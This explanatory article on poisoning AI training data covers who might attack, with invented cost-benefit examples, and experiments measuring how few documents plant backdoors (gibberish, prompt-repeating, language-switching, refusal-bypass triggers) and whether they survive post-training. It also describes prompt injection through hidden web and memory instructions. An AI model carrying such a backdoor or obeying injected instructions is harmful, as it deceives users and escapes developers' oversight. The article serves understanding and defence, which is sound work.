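# Poisoning AI training data: who has reason to do it, and how serious a security threat it is

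## What poisoning training data means

Data poisoning means deliberately placing or altering data so that a model that learns from it behaves as the attacker wants. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Later work covered attacks on spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, widened the problem because their developers gather training text from the open web. Anthropic, which makes Claude, points out that anyone can publish text online that might end up in a model's training data.

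Between publishing a page and changing a model, however, lie several steps that the publisher does not control.

### From a web page to a chatbot

Suppose a small review site publishes a page recommending a made-up smart wristband as the best on the market. Before any model can learn from the page, a crawler (a program that follows links and saves what it finds) has to collect it. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many also use Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly releases snapshots of the web. Many sites block crawlers, and no crawler covers everything, so the page may never be collected.

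Developers then curate the crawled pages, turning them into a training set. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order. Software extracts the main text from each page's code and identifies its language. Rules then remove documents with, for instance, too much repetition or too many symbols, and a last pass removes near-duplicates, which limits the effect of publishing almost the same text many times. Some pipelines also use a classifier to score each document for quality. Zhang and colleagues ran fluent but deliberately wrong material through four public pipelines and concluded that curation selects documents for their format without checking whether the content is correct. Commercial developers keep their own pipelines private and may check more.

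Text that survives goes into pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The model receives the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to predict each token from the ones before it. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. At most, the wristband page makes the model slightly more likely to predict certain words after certain others. The model does not keep the page as a document it can look up.

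A pretrained model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant or agent, using a smaller and more controlled set of data. NIST illustrates the process with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. People write sample answers, which the model learns to imitate. People also compare alternative answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. The assistant is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers then deploy the assistant, often with a web search tool, and other companies may adapt it or build products on it, so a fault in one model can appear in many products.

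### Who can alter the data, and where

Outsiders can poison training data before a crawl collects it, by publishing their own pages or posting comments on other people's. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of comments. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two more methods. Some image datasets consist only of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures later. If a domain on the list has lapsed, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from the ones the compilers saw. Other datasets copy sites such as Wikipedia on a predictable schedule, so a bad edit made just before the copy stays in the dataset even if volunteers revert it minutes later. Unlike commenting on a random page, both methods let an attacker target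 a particular dataset with some confidence. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six of which now use a check that detects swapped files.

For planted text in general, Graf and colleagues define an inclusion probability, the chance that one attempted injection ends up in the final training set:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

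The upright bar means "given that". The first term is the chance that a page accepts the attacker's text, which site owners control. The second is the chance that the text then appears in what the crawler extracts, which crawler operators and developers control. The third is the chance that the text survives curation, which developers control. Because the terms multiply, one strict stage can defeat an attacker who gets past the other two. An attacker can improve the odds a little by testing text against developers' public filtering tools. Anthropic likewise argues that the attacker's main difficulty was always getting access to data that will enter a training set, more than the number of documents.

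During post-training, developers often recruit large numbers of contractors to write sample answers and rank alternatives, and NIST lists both kinds of data as possible targets for poisoning. One contractor contributes little, but the dataset is far smaller than the one used in pretraining, and the contractor's work doesn't have to be collected by a web crawl to get into it.

Insiders have the widest reach. An employee with the right permissions, or an intruder using that employee's account, could change a dataset at any stage or loosen the filters that protect it. Graf et al. and Carlini et al. both assume attackers have no inside help, so estimates of what outsiders can achieve are a poor guide to what insiders could do. NIST distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which someone alters the model directly, for example by offering a pretrained model with a hidden fault for others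 to download.

### Three aims

Some attackers want to degrade a model's overall performance. For example, a protest service feeds crawlers readable computer code with broken logic, hoping that future models will write bad code. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that developers' ordinary performance tests usually reveal damage this widespread.

A backdoor is harder to notice, because the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger (a word, a string or a situation). For example, a model might answer normally until a prompt contains a certain phrase, and then produce gibberish. Anthropic and its research partners planted this backdoor in test models using 250 documents. They chose gibberish because it is easy to measure. An attacker would probably want something more useful, such as a phrase that switches off a model's refusals, a possibility NIST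 mentions.

Belief manipulation needs no trigger, because the attacker wants the model to favour a claim, brand or narrative for every user. For example, a model might prefer one aircraft maker to its rival whenever somebody compares them. Of the three aims, this one is the hardest to tell apart from ordinary web content, because fans, paid reviewers and press offices publish one-sided text every day. The wristband page is an attempt at poisoning if it is one of fifty that a seller commissioned to sway future models, but just bad data if a careless reviewer wrote it.

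Authors classify these attacks differently. Graf and colleagues count making a model produce nonsense after a chosen phrase as a way of degrading it, while NIST has a further category, targeted poisoning, for attacks that change the output on a few chosen inputs.

### Poisoning, retrieval and prompt injection

The wristband has a real counterpart. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a report on China's trade in AI recommendations, describes how chatbots recommended a smart wristband that did not exist. Marketers in this trade had mass-published fake reviews and invented experts for AI systems to pick up. Lian Yunbo, who heads an AI centre at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told the paper that he would not treat all such cases alike. He would first ask whether the problem arose while the model was learning, or later, while it was gathering material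 and acting on it. A false product claim on a web page can reach a user in three ways.

With poisoning, the page gets through curation and into the training data. A model released months later recommends the wristband because it learned the claim in training, even without an internet connection. Taking the page down doesn't change that model, so its developer would have to retrain it or correct it in some other way.

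Retrieval involves no training. A user asks for a good wristband, and the chatbot searches the web, finds the planted page and repeats it. This works best for queries with few credible sources, known as data voids. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* describes how chatbots fall back on blog posts for such queries. In a BBC article that SoylentNews reposted as *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the journalist Thomas Germain recounts spending 20 minutes on a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. According to The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn*, leading AI systems were citing the page as fact within 24 hours. The effect can fade as quickly once the page is gone or the search engine demotes it.

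In prompt injection, the planted text is a command rather than the false evidence used in plain retrieval. The page instructs any assistant that opens it to recommend the wristband, perhaps in text invisible to human readers. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. The instruction can also take effect later. Search Engine Journal's *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* gives the example of a finance chief who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog. A hidden instruction behind the button is saved to her assistant's memory, and six weeks later the assistant recommends the vendor it named.

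Everyday usage blurs these distinctions, so a headline about poisoning may concern a model whose training data nobody touched. Microsoft calls the button trick "AI recommendation poisoning". Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?*, an explainer for marketers, applies the word to hostile reviews and posts that AI search systems might crawl, index or retrieve. Even NIST, which otherwise distinguishes attackers who control training data from those who control the pages a model reads at run time, refers to "poisoning" a retrieval database, which it covers under prompt injection.

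### Why the answer rarely reveals the route

The user sees the same recommendation in every case. Chatbots combine what they learned in training with what they fetch, and Germain notes in the article on SoylentNews that it "isn't always clear" when they are searching. A cited link suggests retrieval, although the model might have recommended the product anyway. An assistant can also use a page without citing it or act on an instruction it stored weeks before, so a missing link is weak evidence that the recommendation came from training.

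Timing is a better clue. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports on researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited it within a week, though most of the other topics the researchers tried were not picked up. A week leaves little time to collect and curate data, then train and release a model, so the tools much more likely retrieved the posts than learned the concept in training. Timing does not help with a claim that has been online for two years.

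If a product allows it, an observer can turn off web search, clear the assistant's memory and ask again. If the answer still mentions the wristband, training is the more likely source, although the model could have learned the name from honest coverage of the scam. Few public accounts of manipulated chatbots include this test. That omission matters in the debate over the Pravda network, a group of Russian propaganda sites whose claims have appeared in chatbot answers.

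### What "major" and "marginal" can mean

People who call poisoning a major threat may mean that attacks happen often, that one attack would do great harm, or that poisoning is a better option for an attacker than other ways of attacking the same system. People who call the threat marginal may be denying any of these claims, so the two sides are often answering different questions. For example, a security manager who has never seen a case and a researcher who worries about one backdoor in a widely used model may both be right.

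Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. In a 2025 chapter on predictive systems such as classifiers, NIST judged that poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process, although it listed a few documented cases. In its chapter on generative models, NIST called scraped web data a large potential attack surface. Any count of attacks also depends on what qualifies as one. Zhang and colleagues found output from protest tools in Common Crawl, which shows that planted text reached an archive but not that it changed a model. A count would also miss a good backdoor until somebody used it.

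Harm depends on what the attacker plants, how many products share the model and how long the fault lasts. A model that produces gibberish in response to an odd phrase is a nuisance, but a coding assistant that adds security holes to its users' software is much worse. Graf and colleagues note that repair may require retraining a model from scratch. Evidence for the severe cases is thinner than for the mild ones. Anthropic says that its experiments used low-stakes behaviours and that it remains unclear whether the pattern they showed holds for more harmful behaviours or larger models.

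How poisoning compares with other attacks depends on the attacker. Someone selling a fake wristband can put up a page tonight for search tools to find. Poisoning would add little for him even if it worked, because he would have to wait for a crawl, a filter and a model release, all outside his control. But a web page won't work for an attacker whose target never searches the web, or for one who wants to hide a behaviour in the model until a chosen trigger appears.

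## What different attackers would gain

The wristband seller had little use for poisoning because a web page would achieve the same thing sooner. Other attackers have different alternatives, so we can't predict from the potential gain alone whether they would try poisoning. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Manipulating Machine Learning* that attackers have "strong incentives" to manipulate automated decisions. A survey, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicted that better detection would make poisoning more expensive, perhaps enough to discourage attempts. Both claims could be true, so it helps to consider gain and cost together.

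### The payoff as an inequality

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, treat security as a branch of economics. Attackers act when they expect the benefit to exceed the cost, and defences work by raising the cost or by making failure more painful. For poisoning, an attempt is worthwhile when:

P(enough poison included) × P(behaviour survives) × P(profit before discovery) × gain − cost − expected punishment > value of the best alternative

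Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The inclusion probability applies to a single attempt, so it differs from the chance that enough poison is included. If an attacker needs *n* documents in the training set and each attempt has an inclusion probability *p*, he has to make about *n*/*p* attempts. At the 0.13% that Graf and colleagues estimate for web comments, getting 250 documents in would take roughly 192,000 attempts. An attacker can therefore improve his chance of getting enough poison in by making more attempts, but this takes more effort and probably makes him more visible.

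The planted behaviour has to survive post-training and the developer's tests. The attacker profits only if the right people use the model before anyone finds and removes the fault. Expected punishment is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. The best alternative is the most the attacker could gain, after costs, by putting the same time and money into something else. It is worth at least zero because the attacker can always do nothing.

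This kind of reasoning can show who has a motive and which quantity a defence would have to change. It can't provide the probabilities, which nobody outside the large developers can measure for a commercial model. It also assumes that attackers weigh the likely gains and risks before acting, which an angry employee may not do.

Apruzzese and colleagues point out that, in security in general, the attacker's payoff doesn't equal the victim's loss. A protester who earns nothing could still force a developer into an expensive retraining run. Apruzzese and colleagues advise defenders to first estimate how likely an attack is, based on the attacker's benefit and the resources the attack requires, and then weigh that likelihood against the damage.

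### Two worked examples

Suppose a criminal wants to run his own code on other people's computers. He targets coding agents, which are assistants that write software and run commands on the user's machine. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor of this sort in small test models. All the numbers here are invented. The criminal has a 20% chance of getting enough poison into a training set, a 10% chance that the backdoor survives, a 30% chance of cashing in before discovery, and a possible gain of $5 million:

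0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 × $5,000,000 = $30,000

That is the expected value before costs, and the attacker would wait many months for any payoff. None of the three chances is tiny, but the chance of all three happening is 6 in 1,000.

He could instead buy access to a company's network from an "initial access broker", a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the entry to others. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) found an average asking price of $113,275 across five forums in the second half of 2025, but very high prices on one forum raised that average. On another forum, RAMP, the average was almost $6,400. A year earlier, 39% of offers were between $500 and $1,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*. Buyers may have paid less than these asking prices.

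If he pays $6,400 for a 1 in 20 chance of extorting $1 million, the purchase is worth $50,000 − $6,400 = $43,600 on average. The odds and the $1 million are also invented. He knows the outcome within weeks and can try again the following month. Poisoning would have to offer a gain of about $7.3 million to match that, even if it cost him nothing. But the result is sensitive to these guesses. If the backdoor had a 50% chance of surviving instead of 10%, poisoning would be worth $150,000 before costs, and a patient criminal might prefer it.

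Poisoning is easier to justify for a propagandist. A group that already publishes hundreds of articles a week for human readers and search engines might value changing what a chatbot tells people about one topic at $50,000, and have a 1% overall chance of doing so through training. The expected gain is only $500, but the extra cost is close to zero because the articles already exist and the group only has to let crawlers in. It also gives up no alternative, since the same articles continue to influence readers and search tools.

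The propagandist therefore has reason to try even if the attempt nearly always fails. Many attempts by such groups would be weak evidence that poisoning works.

### Seven kinds of attacker

Attackers differ in how long they can wait, what they must hide and what other methods would achieve their goals. The entries below are judgements based on the inequality, and there is no survey of attackers' motives to check them against.

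| Attacker | Gain | Patience required | Need for secrecy | Easier substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketer | Sales from recommendations | Months, while clients want results sooner | Low: the pages look like advertising | Search manipulation, prompt injection |
| Propagandist | Chatbots that repeat a narrative | Months or years, affordable with steady funding | Low for the claim, higher for the sponsor | Search manipulation, social media |
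| Criminal | Code execution, stolen credentials | Months without income | High until the money arrives | Purchased access, phishing, compromised software packages |
| Intelligence service | Entry to a chosen target, or sabotage in a crisis | Possibly years | Very high | Stolen credentials, flaws in network equipment |
| Rival developer | A weaker competing product | One model generation or more | Very high | Copying a competitor's model through its answers |
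| Protester | Less scraping of creative work | Open-ended | Low for the cause, high for each planted text | Blocking crawlers, lawsuits |
| Insider | Revenge, or payment from outside | Weeks or months | Very high: access logs identify people | Stealing data, models or credentials |

**Marketers** are in much the same position as the propagandist. A page of praise can influence search tools this week and may also end up in a later training set at no extra cost. Few marketers would pay for poisoning separately, because nobody can tell a client whether a page has entered a training set, while the client can easily check whether a chatbot with web search recommends the product. The effect of poisoning may also not last. In their larger test models, Graf and colleagues saw most of a planted brand preference fade after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to answer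 requests.

**Propagandists** can wait longer for results than marketers because they don't need to make sales and often have funding from governments or wealthy backers. Graf and colleagues describe this attacker as using future models to reach the people who consult them. They suggest that less widely used languages may be easier to saturate because there is less competing text. The gains could also be larger in those languages if readers have few other sources, although developers may collect less text in them.

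**Criminals** have the best alternatives to poisoning, and they seem unlikely to wait a year for a model release when their work rewards speed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 32% of them, through voice phishing in 11% and, according to SecurityWeek, with stolen credentials in 9%. When one criminal group broke into a network and handed it to another, the median time between the break-in and the handover was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The groups did this by installing the buyer's tools during the break-in.

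Attackers can also compromise software packages instead of poisoning training data. They hide malicious code in a component that many programmers install, and the code can run as soon as it is installed. Like a poisoned model, the package reaches many victims at once, but the attacker soon learns whether the attack worked. Criminals who want to use a victim's AI agent don't have to poison its training data either. Kutscher describes QUIETVAULT, a credential-stealing program that looks for AI command-line tools on an infected machine and gives them ready-made prompts to search for configuration files.

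**Intelligence services** can wait, and they often care more about one target than about thousands of random victims. In Mandiant's espionage cases, intruders had been inside for a median of 122 days before anyone detected them. But they could collect information throughout that time, whereas a poisoner collects nothing until a model is in use.

The Pentagon is a valuable possible target. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, an article promoting a defence conference, notes that it is adopting commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil. An intelligence service that cannot choose which model learns its poison could still use a trigger to choose whose computers set it off. Hu and colleagues' triggers were file paths containing a company's name, which occur naturally on that company's machines and rarely elsewhere. One drawback for the service is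 that its own government may rely on models trained on the same web pages.

A **rival developer** would have difficulty keeping its advantage. Poisoned text on the open web may end up in its own training set, though it could filter out the pages it planted. Its other competitors would also benefit from the damage, without the expense or the risk of a lawsuit. Poisoning can only make another developer's product worse. A rival that wants to improve its own could use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Kutscher lists distillation attacks as a threat to developers' intellectual property.

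**Protesters** hope that unreliable models will discourage companies from scraping creative work. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people flooding the web with misleading text and artists using Nightshade, a tool that subtly alters images so that models learn the wrong things. TechRadar also says that systems in hospitals or banks may be easier to damage than commercial chatbots, because they often rely on narrower datasets and fewer checks. Damaging those systems could harm patients and customers who had nothing to do with the scraping.

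A protester makes all the effort of an attempt while every artist would share the benefit, which normally discourages people from acting. Free tools reduce this problem by making poisoning easy. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong et al., 2021) reports that Fawkes, which alters personal photos to confuse facial recognition, had more than 500,000 downloads by April 2021. Its users hoped to protect themselves, so their motive was more personal than a protester's, but the downloads suggest that many people will try poisoning when it takes only a few clicks.

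**Insiders** with access to the training data can skip the step that defeats most outsiders, getting poisoned data included. If the criminal's invented chances rise to 90% for inclusion and 50% for survival, the expected gain rises from $30,000 to $675,000. Expected punishment rises too, because investigators would have a short list of people with access. An employee willing to commit a crime could also copy valuable files and sell them immediately.

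An insider may be working for someone else. Kutscher groups espionage with cases of North Korean IT workers, who typically get jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and those cases had the same median of 122 days before detection. A government that can place its people inside an AI company would have both an insider's chance of success and a spy's willingness to wait.

### Delay, lost control and shared gains

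Besides forgoing interest, an attacker who waits while a model is in preparation may lose a website, get arrested or find that a developer has changed its filters. If each month carries a 5% chance of a setback that ends the plan (another invented number), the plan has about a 54% chance of surviving a year, and the criminal's $30,000 falls to about $16,000. A propagandist with permanent staff and thousands of pages would lose much less.

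Control over which model gets poisoned matters most to an attacker with a particular victim in mind. A criminal targeting one bank might poison a model that the bank never uses. Open-data models are easier to target because their sources and filters are public, but commercial models may be worth more to him. Control matters less to protesters, since damage to any large model would serve their cause.

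Whether other people can share the gain depends on the planted behaviour. If a poisoned model drops its refusals when it sees a trigger phrase, anyone who finds that phrase on the public web pages where it appears can use it for free. A backdoor that downloads code from the attacker's web address keeps the gain private, because other criminals who discover the trigger can only send the attacker more victims.

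### Reach, agents and credentials

One successful poisoning attack can reach every user of a model and of the products built on it. This raises the possible gain but also makes discovery more likely. If a backdoor activates on a million machines, someone will probably investigate the first day's cases. An attacker can lower the risk of discovery by using a rarer trigger, but the attack will then affect fewer victims.

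Attackers can gain more by poisoning an agent than by poisoning a chatbot, which can only mislead the person reading its answer. Hu and colleagues describe models that now browse the web, edit files and execute commands. They say coding agents are widely deployed but give no figure for adoption. A coding agent often works with its user's permissions, which may let it read passwords and access tokens stored on the machine. Kutscher reports that criminals already steal long-lived access tokens from software suppliers and use them to enter the systems of the suppliers' customers.

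The same change makes alternatives to poisoning more rewarding, because an agent that can run commands is also a better target for prompt injection. If a backdoor's trigger is an odd string that never occurs naturally, the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page, and he could put an ordinary malicious instruction there instead. Such a backdoor is worth the extra trouble only if the agent would ignore the instruction but still react to the trigger.

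If the trigger occurs naturally on the victim's machine, however, the attacker doesn't have to deliver anything. Agents strengthen the case for poisoning most in cases like this, where the target is valuable and the attacker can't put text in front of its agent.

### Who moves first

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first. The developer can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model, using whatever researchers have learned about attacks in the meantime. Anthropic used this argument to justify publishing its experiments, reasoning that a warning should help defenders more than attackers.

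Radiya-Dixit and colleagues make this argument more fully about facial recognition. Tools such as Fawkes let people alter their photos almost imperceptibly before posting them, in the hope that a system trained on those photos will later fail to recognise an unaltered one. Once a company has scraped a photo, the person who posted it can't change the alteration, but the company can keep trying different training methods on the same photos. The person has no access to the resulting system, so they never find out whether the protection worked.

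The researchers tested two ways a company could exploit this order of moves. In the first, a company that knows about the tool runs it on public photos and trains its system to treat the altered and unaltered versions of each face as the same person. The resulting system resisted the alterations, and a similar approach detected altered photos almost perfectly. In the second, the company waits for newer facial recognition models. Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against a model released in March 2021. A second tool, LowKey, failed against a model that the researchers built on CLIP, which OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey.

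The order is reversed when someone attacks a finished system, for example by wearing a disguise in front of a camera. The defender then commits first and the attacker adapts, which Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say favours the attacker. Prompt injection is similar, because an attacker can try one wording after another on a released assistant until something works. This gives attackers another reason to prefer it to poisoning.

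How well the argument applies to language models depends on what the attacker needs. A person hiding from facial recognition needs the altered photos to defeat every future system, because one good system is enough to identify that person. A criminal needs only one language model to stay poisoned until he gets paid, and a defence that arrives a year later won't help his victims. A facial recognition company can also ignore new photos and keep using old ones, since faces change slowly. A language-model developer could go back to older crawls too, but its model would lack information about recent events and software.

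Fawkes was also public, so a company could generate as many examples of its alterations as it liked, whereas a criminal would keep his method and trigger secret. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concede that secret randomness, different for each user, might defeat a company that trains against a known tool. But they call designing such an attack an open problem, and they expect that the company could still overcome it by waiting.

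A secret trigger makes the trained model harder to inspect. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests didn't reveal the backdoor. Guessing the trigger is also impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and a developer trying a million every second would need about 30 years to try them all. Searching the training data is more promising, because the trigger usually has to appear there, but Hu and colleagues cite work in which it never appears explicitly.

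Inspecting a web-scale dataset takes less work than it might seem, because the developer can discard flagged documents without reading them. Suppose a dataset has a billion documents and a filter wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand. Reading the million false alarms at a minute each would take nearly 17,000 hours, but discarding them would lose only 0.1% of the data.

Catching enough of the poison is harder. If an attacker needs 250 documents and gets 1,000 into the crawl, the filter must remove more than 75% of them. If he gets 10,000 in, it must remove more than 97.5%. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly all the poison. They wrote their most effective poison as ordinary technical prose, which gives a filter little to recognise. But publishing more documents also gives investigators more chances to notice a pattern.

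Attackers may also be able to change an attack after poisoning the data. In Hu and colleagues' design, the model learns a fixed web address, and the attacker can change the program stored there at any time. Because the address is fixed, he has to keep it working for as long as the attack lasts, and anyone who blocks it disables the backdoor in every copy of the model.

Systems that learn continuously from new data give an attacker even more opportunity. *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) studies an attacker who watches such a system change and adjusts each new piece of poison in response, and it describes the threat as potentially more severe than poisoning a fixed dataset. Developers generally pretrain language models in large, separate runs, but an attacker who keeps publishing pages could still test each new release and revise the next batch, with a wait of months for each result.

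The developer has one more chance to respond when the agent acts, because a code-execution backdoor has to produce a command, whatever its trigger. Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, limiting what agents may do and asking a person to confirm risky steps. These controls can also stop harmful commands that come from prompt injection, so a company has reason to adopt them even if it thinks poisoning is unlikely.

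## Experiments on how much poison a model needs

The examples so far have taken 250 documents as enough poison because Anthropic and its partners used that many to make test models produce gibberish. Theirs is one of a handful of experiments in which researchers trained language models from scratch on data they had poisoned themselves. The amount needed depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do and on whether the researchers tested the model before or after post-training.

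### Poison as a share of the data

Until 2024, researchers who poisoned large language models mostly did it during post-training, because pretraining costs so much more. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024; a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who tested curation pipelines) poisoned the pretraining data instead and checked whether the effect lasted in the finished chatbot. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. They then post-trained every model on clean data, first with sample answers and then with pairs of better and worse answers.

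The poison consisted of invented conversations between a user and an assistant, written for one of four aims. Three were backdoors that would make the model respond to a trigger by producing gibberish, repeating its whole prompt (which could expose private instructions) or complying with a harmful request. The fourth was belief manipulation, covering 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. For example, the poison favoured HP printers over Epson's, or described Mont Blanc as higher than Everest.

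Three of the four attacks survived post-training. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts. In models with more than a billion parameters, the prompt-repeating backdoor exposed more text than a hand-written attack on a clean model did. The planted beliefs consistently shifted the models' preferences. The backdoor for harmful requests failed, as poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones. But the poisoned models often became incoherent when the trigger appeared. The researchers suspect that their models were too weak to answer such requests coherently, so a more capable model might have learned the behaviour.

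The team repeated only the gibberish experiment with less poison. The backdoor still survived when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, or one in 100,000.

If an attacker has to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, poisoning gets harder as datasets grow. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 0.1% was 100 million tokens. For the 11 trillion tokens that NIST cites for a large model, 0.1% would be 11 billion, and even 0.001% would be 110 million. But Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of data, so their results couldn't show whether the amount of poison needed grows with the dataset.

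### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether poisoning a larger model, trained on more data, takes more poisoned documents. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed computing budget. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, for eight combinations of model and dataset. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data for each combination and trained every version three times from different random starting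 points, for 72 models in all.

The team planted the gibberish backdoor, which they could measure without any post-training. A backdoor that switches off refusals is harder to test, since a freshly pretrained model hasn't learned to refuse and will often continue a harmful text even without a backdoor. The poisoned documents contained ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens.

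To detect gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ to the second, and so on through all N tokens. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Sensible prose has low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable from the ones before it, while random tokens have very high perplexity. The team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

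The attack did not succeed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them held 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model's share was about 22 times smaller, with no visible loss of effect.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution from the extra clean text. The choice of backdoor probably helps too, because if the trigger never occurs in ordinary writing, additional clean data doesn't contradict what the model learned from the poison.

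The team checked the result with a different behaviour, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training from a publicly released snapshot of Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, taken halfway through its original training. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. An outsider's documents would normally be spread too thinly through the training data for this to matter.

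The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chatbot model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted a formula to the results:

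attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

where n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The researchers warn that slightly different data could produce a different equation, so these are illustrations of how weak the dependence on n is, and nobody should use them as thresholds.

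They also poisoned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's fine-tuning service. The German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model's parameters, had a much larger effect than changing the dataset's size. In the dataset of 1,000, the number of poisoned examples required ranged from 20 at the highest rate to 90 at the lowest. An attacker who doesn't know a developer's settings therefore can't calculate how many poisoned examples will be enough.

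At least one kind of poisoning depends on the share of training examples that are poisoned rather than their number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied a fine-tuning attack in which 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. They also found that some of this poison survived the data-level defences they tested.

### What clean training removes

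The models poisoned with 250 documents were unfinished products. An attacker needs the backdoor to survive whatever the developer does next, and Souly and colleagues found evidence that further training weakens it.

Researchers taught Pythia to switch to German almost every time it saw a trigger phrase, then continued pretraining it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor's success rate slowly declined, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data. They had only three such runs and declined to draw a rule from them. In another test, they inserted five fully poisoned batches near the end of a 143,000-batch training run. The backdoor faded roughly logarithmically, quickly at first and then more slowly. Soon after poisoning, the model sometimes switched language for phrases that only resembled the trigger, but clean training quickly stopped these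 mistakes. A backdoor planted early in training might therefore be weaker by the time the model is released, but also harder to find by accident.

In fine-tuning, the order of the data mattered more. When the researchers put all the poisoned examples at the start and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero.

They also simulated the part of post-training that teaches a model to avoid unwanted behaviour. German answers stood in for harmful ones, so they trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. With 2,000 such examples, the success rate in the 6.9-billion-parameter model fell to almost 0%. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples lowered it to below 30%. This test favoured the defender, because the examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. The researchers say they did not establish how likely backdoors are to survive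 realistic post-training.

The results of Zhang and colleagues make it plausible that a gibberish attack would survive post-training. The effect of their lowest successful dose lasted through clean post-training. That dose was 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, or one million tokens, which is a little over twice the amount in 250 of Souly's documents.

The two experiments suggest that post-training removes a behaviour when it specifically teaches the opposite. Safety training includes many refusals of harmful requests, and the German test included many English answers. Ordinary chat data does little to remove a response to a strange string that never appears in it. But this is a guess from a few cases, and the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024 don't fit it well. Souly and colleagues recount that backdoors in those experiments survived safety training, particularly in larger models. However,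 the researchers had planted those backdoors by fine-tuning, which may have made them stronger than anything an outsider could plant through pretraining.

### From gibberish to a harmful command

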